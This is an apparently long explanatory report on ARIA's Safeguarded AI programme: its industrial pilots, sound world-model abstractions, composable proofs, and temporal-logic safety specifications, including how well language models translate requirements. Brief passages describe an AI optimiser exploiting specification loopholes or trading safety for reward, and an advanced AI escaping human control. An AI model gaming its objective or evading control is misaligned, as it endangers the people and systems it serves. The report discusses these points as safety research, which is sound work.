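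Of the six uses, moving a drug recipe from the laboratory to a factory is more promising than planning factory capacity five to ten years ahead. The safety rules for the recipe are limits on quantities such as temperature, pressure and stirring speed, and engineers have physical models of heat transfer and mixing. Capacity planning depends on future demand, regulation and company strategy, and HASH acknowledges that it could offer only probability estimates under different assumptions. Such estimates can help a planner, but a proof would add little confidence to them.

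The interviews suggest that a guarantee may not be the main thing companies lack. Practitioners often repeated an AI system's analysis by hand even when its error rate was low, because they could not trace or check its reasoning. A certificate might save some of that work. But the most consistent obstacle was access to usable data, some of which stays on the manufacturing equipment that recorded it. Many interviewees also wanted to approve decisions themselves rather than hand them to an automatic controller.

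HASH reports no measured gain from a certified system, though it cites an estimate that temperature breaches cost the pharmaceutical industry more than $35bn a year worldwide. The company planned trials with multinational firms for 2026, and in November ARIA still described it on the programme page as working with industrial partners to build and test solutions. On its own page about the programme, HASH calls its products "Safeguarded AI-ready", which is a much weaker claim than saying they are certified.

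#### Manufacturing, infrastructure and driving

The University of Birmingham and AstraZeneca are working on biopharmaceutical manufacturing. A research post advertised on Jobijoba involved developing mathematical models and algorithms for the manufacturing processes, with a focus on formal safety specifications. The researcher would work with Leonardo Stella and Mirco Giacobbe, whose research on supermartingale certificates ARIA also funds, so the pilot team includes experts in the relevant mathematics.

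The University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* lists the project as active from January 2025 to November 2027. ARIA originally limited pilots to 15 months, so this project may be one of the few it considered extending. The team doesn't seem to have published a process model, a specification or a numerical result.

The software company Mind Foundry and the engineering firm WSP chose a planning problem in ageing infrastructure, deciding what maintenance each structure needs and when. Mind Foundry's *Digital Custodians for Ageing Infrastructure* says that the UK spends £1.5bn a year maintaining 100,000 bridges and other structures, which are now over 50 years old on average. The proposed AI agents would track and predict deterioration, then schedule repairs within a budget. The problem clearly passes the test of economic size, but validating the model would be slow because a repair postponed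 today may not cause trouble for decades.

Mind Foundry also reports a 48% cost saving and a 30% reduction in inspection time at WSP. Those figures come from an existing product that helps people inspect bridges, not from a certified maintenance planner.

The automated driving pilot, SAFER-ADS, received £460,000 and works in simulation. *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (University of York, 2025) describes a plan by Simon Burton's team to study how safety assurance changes as AI goes from narrow tasks, such as recognising objects, to doing more of the driving. The team also planned a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can contain a certificate, but it can also rest on tests and expert judgement, which makes it better suited to an open context. The team does not appear to have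 published the safety case or any simulation results.

Another Oxford pilot, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, concerns AI that manages business processes. The team plans to use PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of specified events in a mathematical model, to compare automated systems with safety benchmarks. This could produce probability bounds, although many business processes don't involve controlling a physical system.

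There seems to be little public information about the telecoms and clinical-trial work beyond the problems in ARIA's call. These included allocating radio channels to reduce transmitters' energy use, and adjusting clinical trials while they are under way.

More may exist in private, because ARIA let the teams keep ownership of their models and control systems and restrict specification information to members of the programme. There is still no pilot for which outsiders can inspect a complete world model, a numerical safety target and a proof about the same controller.

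## Building the world model

A forecasting model should be close to the truth most of the time, but a model used for proof must include every behaviour that could break the safety specification, even if it also includes many that will never happen. A simulator that omits power station failures might predict Britain's grid frequency well in almost every second of the year, but a safety proof mainly has to cover the seconds when such failures disturb the grid.

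A controller that plans with a model can also choose bad actions even when the model is accurate on average. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner tends to pick actions about which the model is too optimistic, because it looks for the action with the best predicted outcome. If a model is right about 999 possible actions but wrongly rates one disastrous action above all the others, the planner will choose it.

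### Sound abstraction

A sound abstraction is a simplified model that allows everything the detailed model can do. Dalrymple and colleagues define it with two sets of states. The detailed system has states X and dynamics f. The simplified one has states A and dynamics g, and a relation a matches each detailed state to its simplified counterparts. The abstraction is sound if

f∘a ⪯ a∘g

where the left-hand operation comes first. In words, let the detailed system take a step and then look up the simplified state it has reached. The result must be among those the simplified model allows if you look up the starting state first and then take a step.

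An upper bound on the risk in the simplified model is therefore also an upper bound on the risk in the detailed one. The reverse isn't true, because the simplified model may contain failures that the detailed system can never reach. A sound abstraction can thus cause false alarms, but it can't make the detailed model look safer than it is.

In the toy battery, for example, the deviation x can take infinitely many values, which a computer can't check one at a time. Only the size of the deviation matters, because the equation x′ = 0.8x + w treats positive and negative deviations alike. The simplified model therefore has three states based on size: calm (up to 0.1 Hz), strained (between 0.1 and 0.2 Hz) and failed (beyond 0.2 Hz).

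The chance of moving from calm to strained depends on where the system is in the calm interval. From a deviation of 0.1 Hz, the next deviation averages 0.08 Hz, so a disturbance of more than 0.02 Hz, or one standard deviation, takes it past 0.1 Hz. The probability of this is 15.9%. From zero, the disturbance would have to exceed five standard deviations, which has a probability of less than one in a million. The simplified model doesn't record the exact deviation, so it keeps the whole range of probabilities.

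| From | To calm | To strained | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 84.1% to almost 100% | almost 0 to 15.9% | almost 0 to one in a billion |
| Strained | 0.1% to 84.1% | 15.9% to 98.8% | one in a billion to 2.3% |

This is an interval Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states in which each transition has a lower and an upper bound on its probability. The "decision" is the controller's choice of action. The battery's controller is already fixed, so each state has one row. If engineers were still choosing the controller, each state would have a row for every available action.

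To bound the risk, a computer works backwards from the end of the minute. Let u(k, s) be the highest possible probability of failing within k seconds from state s. It is 1 if the system has already failed and 0 if no time remains. Otherwise,

u(k, s) = max Σ p(s′) u(k − 1, s′)

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum runs over all probabilities p that fit the ranges in the table and add up to 1. From strained, the answer is 2.3% for one second. From calm, it is about 70% for 60 seconds.

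That bound is correct but far too high to be useful, since the real probability of failure in the toy model is about one in ten million. The bound is so high because the simplified model allows a strained system to stay at 0.2 Hz, where it is most likely to fail and least likely to recover, whereas the actual controller would quickly move it away. With 200 intervals, each 0.001 Hz wide, the bound falls to less than two in ten million. Engineers can therefore regain precision by using more computing time, at least when a system has few variables.

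A standard abstraction of this kind also yields only one controller, and changing that controller later voids the guarantee. Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, instead compute a set of permitted actions for each cell. Any choice from these sets keeps the probability of success above the required level. A second program can then choose among the permitted actions to optimize performance while the system runs, and it can use an approximate model without weakening the guarantee. In one example, a simulated car with noisy steering must reach a target area and avoid obstacles with at least 90% probability. Across their benchmarks, the method improved performance in return for a slightly weaker guarantee. For a battery, such a method might allow the controller to reduce wear or trade electricity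 within certified limits.

### Chance and worst cases

The intervals in the table come from simplification, but engineers may also be unsure of the equation itself. In the earlier example, they know only that the standard deviation of the disturbances is between 0.01 and 0.03 Hz. At 0.01 Hz, the battery practically never fails. At 0.02 Hz, it fails in about one minute in ten million, and at 0.03 Hz, in about three minutes in a thousand.

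Treating all the values as equally likely doesn't solve this problem, because the result depends on which quantity engineers apply it to. If every standard deviation in the range is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it exceeds 0.02. If every variance (the square of the standard deviation) is equally likely, the chance is 62.5%. Dalrymple makes a general version of this argument for ARIA's programme, which is that some sets of possibilities have no natural probabilities, nor even a natural meaning of "uniform". The safe course is to prove the bound for the worst value, 0.03.

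Hardly any system would pass if everything were treated as a worst case, though that would be simpler. An opponent who could add 0.05 Hz every second would push the toy battery from zero to beyond 0.2 Hz in eight seconds. The chance that eight random disturbances in a row would all be at least that large and in the same direction is about two in a billion billion, so ignoring the probabilities would mean rejecting a good controller.

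The battery model therefore needs both random disturbances and a worst case over their unknown spread. Human behaviour usually needs the worst-case treatment. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could model it both accurately and understandably. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of which may be random, and proving safety for every combination. A grid model might include the assumption that anywhere between none and all of a town's electric cars start charging at six o'clock. An engineer can read and challenge this assumption without a theory of why people plug in their cars.

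A convex set of probability distributions can represent both chance and worst cases. A set is convex if, for any members P and Q, it also contains every mixture λP + (1 − λ)Q with λ between 0 and 1. Each row of the table defines such a set, containing every way to divide 100% among the three next states within the stated ranges. A set with one member represents pure chance, while the set of all distributions over some outcomes represents complete ignorance about which will happen.

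Including the mixtures doesn't make the worst case worse, because the risk under a mixture lies between the risks under P and Q. It also makes the worst case easier to compute. The expected risk is a weighted sum, so for a set like those in the table its maximum occurs at a corner, and a computer has to check only finitely many corners.

The order of events matters with these sets. Suppose an opponent wins by matching a coin toss. The chance of winning is 50% if the opponent chooses before the toss, but 100% if the opponent chooses after seeing the coin. Modellers must therefore state what is known at each moment. The interval model of the battery in effect lets the worst case change every second in response to the current state, which is more pessimistic than assuming one fixed but unknown value. This is generally safe for a proof, but it may make the result less precise.

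### One basis for many modelling languages

Engineers already have good languages for different kinds of system. Differential equations describe continuous change, such as changes in a grid's frequency. Markov processes describe random moves between states, such as a cable failing and being repaired. Petri nets work well for describing competition for shared resources, such as two broken transformers waiting for one repair crew. Hybrid automata combine continuous change with sudden switches, such as a battery changing from charging to discharging. A model of a real grid may need all four, and a proof in one language doesn't automatically apply in another.

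ARIA is betting that category theory can give these languages a common basis. Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies things through the connections between them and how those connections combine, without looking at what the things are made of. Ammann argues that Petri nets, hybrid automata, electronic circuits and computer programs are all diagrams, meaning collections of objects related by specific rules. If so, one set of rules for joining diagrams and reasoning about them could work for every language.

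Dalrymple wanted a "meta-ontology", a framework in which experts and AI systems could write their own lists of the kinds of thing a model may contain. The programme does not try to list them all itself, because he thought such a list would never be finished. He compared the framework to the relational model of data that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which gave companies a general way to organise and query whatever they chose to store in their databases.

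In his call for theory projects, Dalrymple asked for three ways of joining models, even models of different kinds. A system can switch between modes, such as a battery's normal and fault modes. Two systems can run side by side with the same values for any quantities they share, such as the frequency of a battery and a grid. The output of one model can set the parameters of another, as a weather model might set the likely output of wind farms.

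A common language is a sensible bet for a funder that doesn't know which applications will succeed, but putting the underlying mathematics, such as a differential equation, into a diagram doesn't make it any easier to analyse.

### What composition buys

The main practical reason for joining models in a disciplined way is to reuse proofs. Checking five one-variable components separately, with 100 intervals each, means checking 500 cells, compared with 10 billion if they are checked together. An engineer who replaces one component needs to recheck only its proof and its connections to the others.

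However, components that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. Suppose a battery corrects 120% of the grid's frequency deviation each second. Without disturbances, a deviation of 0.10 Hz becomes −0.02 and then 0.004, so it dies away and the battery passes its own test. Two such batteries on the same grid correct 240% together. The deviation then goes from 0.10 to −0.14 and then to 0.196, and the oscillation keeps growing.

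The proof about each part must therefore state what it assumes about the others, and somebody must prove those assumptions. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. For example, the battery's proof might assume that the frequency meter is accurate to within 0.005 Hz and conclude that the probability of violating the ±0.2 Hz limit is then at most p. If a second proof shows that the meter exceeds this error with a probability of at most q, the whole system's risk of violating the limit is at most p + q. This bound holds even if the two kinds of failure are related.

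Circular assumptions need more care. We could prove that the battery behaves if the grid does, and that the grid behaves if the battery does, and both proofs would still be correct if neither behaved. One remedy is to prove that each part behaves for the next second provided the other has behaved until now. If both start safely, the proof then extends one second at a time. Ammann's reading list includes a 2026 paper on applying assume-guarantee reasoning to Lyapunov functions, the energy-like quantities that engineers use to prove that a system settles down. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who wrote it, each lead one of ARIA's theory projects.

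Composition can also loosen the overall bound, because each proof allows for the worst behaviour of the neighbouring parts, and those worst cases may never occur together. If the parts interact strongly, the combined bound may be too loose to use, and engineers may have to analyse them as one system.

### What the theory teams and tools have delivered

The theory teams' joint definition of the programme's languages does not appear to be public. ARIA planned for one lead author to deliver it in a second phase of work ending in September 2026, and Ammann still described it as an aim in May. The ARIA programme page lists each team's topic, such as probabilistic string diagrams or event structures, but no results.

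The most developed common language is the stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net, or SDCPN, which HASH uses for its supply chains. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed it at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions. According to the ARIA SgAI Notebook, an SDCPN adds four features to an ordinary Petri net: tokens carry data (which is what "coloured" means), events happen after random delays, the data can change continuously according to differential equations, and those equations can include random noise.

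The Notebook's model of a nitrogen supplier shows the benefits and drawbacks of adding these features. In the simplest version, a customer's tank holds up to 54 units, and the supplier sends more whenever the customer has used eight. This rule ignores the nitrogen that boils away, so the tank can run empty before the customer has used eight units, and then no order ever goes out. Because this version has finitely many states, a computer can explore all of them and either find such a deadlock or prove that there is none.

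The full version describes the liquid level and pressure as continuous quantities, which is far more realistic. But it has infinitely many states, so the exhaustive check no longer works. The Notebook calls formal guarantees for such models an open research problem. Simulation can still estimate how often the tank runs dry, and special sampling methods can estimate very rare events, but neither gives a proven upper limit. The language can already describe the toy battery and its disturbances, but the proof has to come from another method, such as an interval abstraction like the one above.

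Jade Master, a leader of one of the theory teams, reports progress on the categorical foundations of SDCPNs in Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*. Her team has also developed a way to check these models by random sampling, which is now part of HASH's modelling software, Petrinaut. Sampling is useful, but it doesn't cover every possible run of a model. Master says the team will continue into a third phase of the programme, although ARIA lists the team's original project as closed.

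CatColab, another tool on Ammann's reading list, makes composition easier to understand. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) describes the January release, which let users build models from other models. By June, users could do this in all of the tool's modelling languages by declaring which variables the parts share. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) shows a food chain built from two copies of the same predator–prey diagram. Rabbits are the predators in one copy and the prey in the other, so joining the copies at "rabbit" links grass, rabbits and foxes.

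The June version also lets users write and simulate systems of polynomial differential equations, and has experimental support for importing Petri nets from Petrinaut. Users could write a continuous version of the toy controller this way, because it needs only the equation dx/dt = −0.223x. But these equations have no random terms, so they leave out the disturbances that make the safety question interesting. The release notes mention no safety proofs. CatColab is a step forward because it shows that people can join models on categorical principles in working software, but it does not yet show that they can join proofs about the parts in the same way.

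### A scale for world models

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are hidden in the training data and code | A controller trained only on past grid data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | A neural network that predicts the next frequency |
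| 2 | A learned system that generates probabilistic models of causes and effects, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models made by people | An AI system that proposes several grid models with a probability for each |
| 3 | One or more such models, fully audited by human experts | Grid equations that engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | A model formally proved to be a sound abstraction of fundamental physics | Grid equations derived with proved error limits from the laws of electromagnetism |
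| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the controller never requests more than the battery's rated power |

Most learned neural world models belong at Level 1. A typical one compresses camera images or other measurements into a short list of numbers and learns how each action changes those numbers. Wang and colleagues note that it may be hard to tell whether the numbers still contain information about a hazard. A model trained to predict rewards may have dropped that information because the hazard rarely affected the rewards.

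A world model written by a language model as a readable program could be at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check it. Expert audit puts it at Level 3. HASH's *text to simulation* describes an AI assistant that turns a plain-language description into a Petri net and uses automatic checks to correct it. Such checks can find a deadlock, but they can't detect that the description left out power station failures, so someone who knows the grid still has to read the model.

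The scale is less clear about models that engineers write by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues place these at Level 4 or 5, with aircraft controllers as an example. This seems too generous by their own definitions, since writing an equation by hand does not prove that it follows from physics. The toy battery would be at Level 3 at best, and only if experts agreed that its omissions were harmless.

ARIA's original programme aimed for Levels 2 to 4, and one system can mix levels. A grid model might make very strong physical assumptions about a transformer and much weaker assumptions about customers. Even perfect physics would not answer some questions. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on details of human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

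### Learning a model from data

A learned model can support a proof if engineers can bound its error. For a simple model, this is routine statistics. Suppose engineers watch the toy grid for an hour and calculate the disturbance in each of the 3,600 seconds. If they measure a standard deviation of 0.02 Hz, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0195 to 0.0205 Hz. An interval that would miss the true value only once in a million times runs from about 0.0188 to 0.0212 Hz. Using the upper end of this wider interval raises the calculated risk roughly sevenfold, to about seven in ten million, which still meets a target of one in a million.

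This works only because the calculation assumes that the disturbances are Gaussian and independent. The hour of data provides very little information about other kinds of rare events. If no power station fails in 3,600 seconds, the rule of three from the discussion of testing gives an upper limit of about one failure in 1,200 seconds, which still allows a 5% chance of a failure in any given minute. The reliability of a measured error in situations missing from the data therefore depends on the assumptions used to extend it to them.

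The same problem is much worse for neural world models. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, cites research in which neural networks learned world models with a measurable abstraction error, a limit on how far the simplified model departs from the environment. But he says that current estimates tend to be conservative, and that many assume a fixed pattern of data or a fully explored environment. Both assumptions soon fail once a controller starts to improve. In his example, a warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor discovers a shortcut, and the model predicts that the shortcut is safe because it has no data on the forklifts there.

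Delgrange proposes updating the error estimate continuously and refusing to certify routes for which there is too little data. A related method, safe policy improvement, keeps every model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new controller only if it is better under all of them. It handles gaps in the data by assuming the worst case within a set, just as the battery proof does for an unknown standard deviation. It works best for small systems with fixed data sets. For larger systems, there are theorems about deep learning but not yet practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

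Delgrange also proposes that a language model write world models as programs for PRISM or similar checkers, and revise them whenever the checker or new experience exposes a fault. His paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. There is still no evidence that a large neural world model's error can be bounded tightly enough for a useful safety proof.

### Is the world too complex to model?

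The most common objection to this approach is that no model could be accurate enough for a system that interacts with the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues first reply that a model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If a controller is certain to meet its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the controller meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps.

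The formula is right, but it sets a very high standard. For the battery to stay below a one in a million risk over 60 seconds, ε can't exceed about 1.7 in 100 million, or roughly one error every two years. Engineers might be able to justify that figure for a battery's electronics, but it is hard to see how they could justify it for the behaviour of drivers or the economy without making the set of allowed behaviours so large that the proof fails.

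Their second reply is that an advanced AI that escaped human control would be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require the world to be predictable enough for an accurate model to exist. This is less convincing, because a system can succeed through feedback without predicting much, as the toy battery does when it corrects each deviation after it appears. And even if an AI system does have an accurate model, that model may be in a form that no person can audit and no verifier can use.

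The third reply is that every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model merely states them openly. Testing does assume that future use will resemble the trials, but this assumption is much simpler than a full account of how a grid or a road works, and a test on the real system includes mechanisms that nobody thought to write down. A written model does let critics find and dispute particular assumptions. Critics of a battery model could point out that it omits power station failures, and engineers could add them. But if nobody can list a system's important causes, critics can't tell which ones the model omits.

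## Writing the safety specification

A world model describes everything that might happen. The specification must define which of those outcomes are acceptable, precisely enough for a computer to check. "Keep the grid stable" is too vague. One engineer might take it to mean that the frequency must always stay within ±0.2 Hz of its nominal value, while another might let it leave that range as long as it always returns.

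### From a sentence to a formula

An engineer first chooses a quantity in the world model, such as the battery's frequency deviation, and sets a threshold for it. For example, "safe" could mean that the deviation is within ±0.2 Hz, which is either true or false at each moment. The engineer then has to state when "safe" must be true.

Temporal logic does this with a few operators, which combine with the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, explain the main ones informally:

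- **G p** ("always") means that p holds at every moment from now on.
- **F p** ("eventually") means that p holds at some moment, now or later.
- **p U q** ("until") means that q holds at some moment and p holds until then.

This version, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes the order of events but not the time between them. Signal temporal logic adds time limits and works directly with measurements. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "within half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots" must be converted to 1,800 seconds, 3,048 metres and 102.89 metres per second before they can go into a formula.

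Let G₆₀ mean "throughout the next 60 seconds" and F₆₀ "at some moment in the next 60 seconds". National Grid ESO's requirement that the frequency return to the statutory range within 60 seconds of a large fall could then become

G (low → F₆₀ normal)

where the arrow means "if … then", "low" means below 49.5 Hz and "normal" means 49.5 Hz or above.

The battery's requirement also needs a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994 and which has an operator P for this purpose. The requirement becomes

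start → P≥0.999999 (G₆₀ safe)

where "start" means that the deviation is within ±0.02 Hz. In words, from any such starting point, the probability of staying within ±0.2 Hz for the next minute is at least 99.9999%. As before, if the spread of the disturbances is uncertain, this has to hold for the worst case. The limit of one in a million is only an example, and choosing a real one is a social question as much as a technical one.

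### Small changes make different claims

Whether the same battery meets that limit depends on details missing from the original sentence. The table gives the approximate risk in the toy model from the worst starting point in each case.

| Requirement | Risk of violation |
|---|---|
| Start within ±0.02 Hz and stay within ±0.2 Hz for a minute | 1 in 10 million |
| The same, for an hour | 7 in a million |
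| The same, for a year | 6% |
| The same, for ever | 100% |
| Start within ±0.1 Hz and stay within ±0.2 Hz for a minute | 5 in 10 million |
| Start anywhere within ±0.2 Hz and stay there for a minute | 2.4% |
| Start within ±0.02 Hz and never have two readings in a row outside ±0.2 Hz during a minute | 5 in a billion |
| Start within ±0.02 Hz and be within ±0.2 Hz at the end of a minute | 2 in a billion |

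This battery cannot satisfy an "always" requirement with no time limit, because a Gaussian disturbance will eventually be large enough to push the frequency out of the band. If someone writes G where they meant G₆₀, no verifier can confirm the specification.

The starting range is easy to overlook. After a minute of normal running, the battery's deviation is outside ±0.02 Hz about 55% of the time, so a certificate that covers only starts within that range can't simply be renewed every minute. With a starting range of ±0.1 Hz, the starting condition would fail only about 0.3% of the time, and the risk would still be below one in a million.

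Tolerating a single reading outside the band cuts the risk more than twentyfold. The formula is G₅₉ F₁ safe, which means that at every second the battery is either safe or will be safe at the next reading. Whether such a brief excursion matters depends on the equipment connected to the grid.

The last row shows why the position of P matters. The risk of being outside the band at any given second is at most about 2 in a billion, but the risk of being outside it at some point in the minute is more than 50 times higher. A company could truthfully advertise the smaller figure even if its customers care about the larger one.

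### How a specification differs from a reward

Engineers often train controllers to increase the total score that a reward function gives their behaviour. Suppose the battery loses points each second in proportion to the square of the grid frequency's deviation from its target. An hour spent exactly 0.01 Hz off target then gets the same score as an hour of perfect control except for one second at 0.6 Hz off target, even though that one second breaks the statutory limit.

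A large penalty for leaving the band helps, but enough income can still outweigh it. If the battery earns money by trading electricity and leaving the band costs £1m, an extra one in a million chance of leaving it costs £1 on average. A controller trained to maximise income minus penalties will take that risk for any trade that earns more than £1. Under the PCTL requirement, no amount of income can justify exceeding the probability limit.

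Dalrymple and colleagues count rewards with an upper limit as a special case of specifications, but they exclude unlimited rewards because completely satisfying a specification must be at least conceivable, so that there is no pressure to optimise further. With an unlimited reward, a higher score is always possible, possibly through a loophole.

They also point out that specifications can express requirements that rewards typically can't. Some compare several runs of a system, such as a rule that a tiny change in the frequency reading must never cause a big change in the battery's power. Others concern what would have happened otherwise, such as a rule that the grid must never be worse off than it would have been without the battery.

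A specification can still have loopholes if it uses a convenient measure in place of what people care about. For example, a limit on the average deviation from 50 Hz over ten seconds would permit large swings in both directions that cancel out. Ordinary controllers might never behave like that, but a powerful optimiser could produce such swings if they improved its score.

### A safe following distance

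*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a safety specification for driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car can't avoid every accident that other drivers might cause, so RSS is meant to ensure that it never causes one itself. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formal rules, starting with "do not hit someone from behind".

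The worst case they allow for is that the front car suddenly brakes hard while the car behind is speeding up. The rear car keeps accelerating until its reaction time is over, and only then brakes. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

where v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking it will then apply, and B is the hardest braking by the front car. (If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.)

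Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a reaction time of 1 s, an acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking by the front car of 8 m/s². While reacting, the rear car travels 31.5 m and reaches 33 m/s. The front car stops within 56.25 m. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 136.1 m to stop, so the gap must be

31.5 + 136.1 − 56.25 ≈ 111 m.

If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs only 90.75 m, and the gap falls to 66 m.

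Comparing stopping distances is enough because the front car brakes harder. If the two speeds ever become equal, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. RSS also requires the rear car to respond whenever the gap becomes unsafe. Once its reaction time has passed, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof shows that no collision can happen between one safe moment and the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) turns the rules into theorems in a formal model, for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars heading towards each other.

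The proof is the same whether the car is assumed to brake at 4 m/s² or 6 m/s², so it can't show which figure is right. Suppose a car keeps a 66 m gap on a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s². If the car in front makes an emergency stop, the rear car will hit it at about 19 m/s, or nearly 70 km/h. The crash wouldn't disprove the theorem, which assumes that the rear car can brake at 6 m/s².

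Extremely cautious values would be impractical. If B were infinite, every car would have to treat the one in front as if it were already stationary. That would raise the 66 m gap to 122 m and, according to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values, perhaps with different ones for wet or icy roads. This seems right, because the choice trades road capacity against crash risk, and manufacturers have a commercial interest in shorter gaps.

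### A scale for specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety on a scale from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A controller trained only to earn money |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition | Engineers watch the battery and say whether it seems safe |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system nobody can inspect | A chatbot decides whether the grid is "stable" |
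| 3 | Handwritten formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | The battery's ±0.2 Hz requirement |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | "Never hit a pedestrian", with a network that identifies pedestrians |
| 5 | A formula built from parts that AI wrote and people checked | Grid rules drafted by AI and reviewed by engineers |
| 6 | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive safety, which take substantial effort | A full set of rules for running a grid |
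| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in every situation | None exists |

The scale combines how much a specification covers with who wrote it, though the two can vary independently. The battery's requirement is at Level 3 because it leaves out fires, voltage and every other hazard, but it is easier to trust than a thousand pages of AI-written rules at Level 5. A grid operator would probably do better with a few Level 3 requirements for the worst failures than with an unfinished Level 6 specification.

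Levels 3 to 6 are more realistic when the specification describes the whole system rather than its parts. Nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but it is fairly easy to define a collision between a car and a person. Engineers can then prove that the car as a whole is safe, provided the model includes the mistakes the car's camera might make.

### Finding faults in a specification

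*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that even students and researchers who have learned LTL misread some of its operators. A verification tool will apply the formula it receives, even if the writer meant something else.

People can't reliably check a specification by reading its formulas. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people the rules for a simple game of capture the flag and a specification for one team's robots. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no such plan existed. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve bad specifications, and those who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were overconfident. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no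 significant difference. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on human audit, as ARIA's does.

Other checks look for particular faults, such as vacuous truth. A rule of the form "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. The rule "if the frequency falls below 49.8 Hz, the battery supplies power within a second" is therefore true of a battery that does nothing, provided the frequency never falls that far in the model. A tool can detect this fault by checking whether the "if" part can ever be true in the model.

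A specification can also fail by leaving out half of a rule. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested a requirement that allowed manual override except under two named conditions. Language models often translated it as a formula saying that override was permitted if neither condition held. That formula does not restrict override when one of the conditions holds, so a system that always permits override would satisfy it.

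Clauses can also contradict each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if RSS also required a car to speed up a little whenever another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same moment. Dalrymple and colleagues mention "rulebooks" for driving, which rank rules by priority. A solver can look for contradictions by searching for any behaviour that satisfies all the clauses. A contradiction among the requirements will make verification fail, but one among the assumptions is worse, because anything follows from it and the proof will succeed.

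A formula that can be satisfied on an endless run may be impossible to satisfy on a run that stops. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a condition that must be true at the first step and, whenever it is true, must be false one step later and true again two steps later. An endless run can satisfy this by alternating between true and false, but a finite run always ends before it has met the last requirement.

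Engineers can use sample trajectories to find faults in a specification that a solver can't detect. For example, a frequency that recovers for one second each minute and spends the other 59 below 49.5 Hz satisfies the earlier formula, G (low → F₆₀ normal). An engineer who sees that run on a graph will immediately object, and can change the formula to require that the frequency recovers and then stays up for, say, five minutes. In a 2025 call for software teams, ARIA asked for interfaces that would let people inspect sample trajectories and revise the specification when they found a counterexample.

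### Translating requirements with AI

Language models can write temporal logic with few syntax errors, but the formulas often mean the wrong thing. Newcomb and Ochoa gave six models 15 real software requirements, five times each. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Only two errors were in syntax, while 32 were missing parts of the requirement and 23 were formulas that could be true even when the system broke the rule. The length of a requirement did not reliably predict its difficulty. One of the hardest was that only the person who started a call could talk and others could only listen. It was hard because the models often left out either the speaker or the listeners.

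Even 83% accuracy is low for a safety specification, because one wrong clause can invalidate the whole specification. If a specification has 20 clauses and the errors are independent, a model with an 83% chance of getting each clause right has about a 2% chance of getting them all right. At 99% per clause, the chance is still only 82%.

Requirements with physical units seem harder. Ye and colleagues had people judge translations of 100 English and 100 Chinese requirements, and the best systems, including Claude Opus 4.7, got only about half right. Automatic scoring had put Claude's accuracy in English at 26%, compared with 53% from the human judges, because it marked some correct formulas wrong when they differed from the reference.

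Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. GPT-4o on its own translated 49 of them (43.8%) into correct formulas. It found nearly all the basic statements but often combined them wrongly. In one case, it required a navigation system to produce its output immediately when the engineers meant eventually. Accuracy rose to 88.4% when a language model only had to break each requirement into nested parts and a fixed program assembled the formula.

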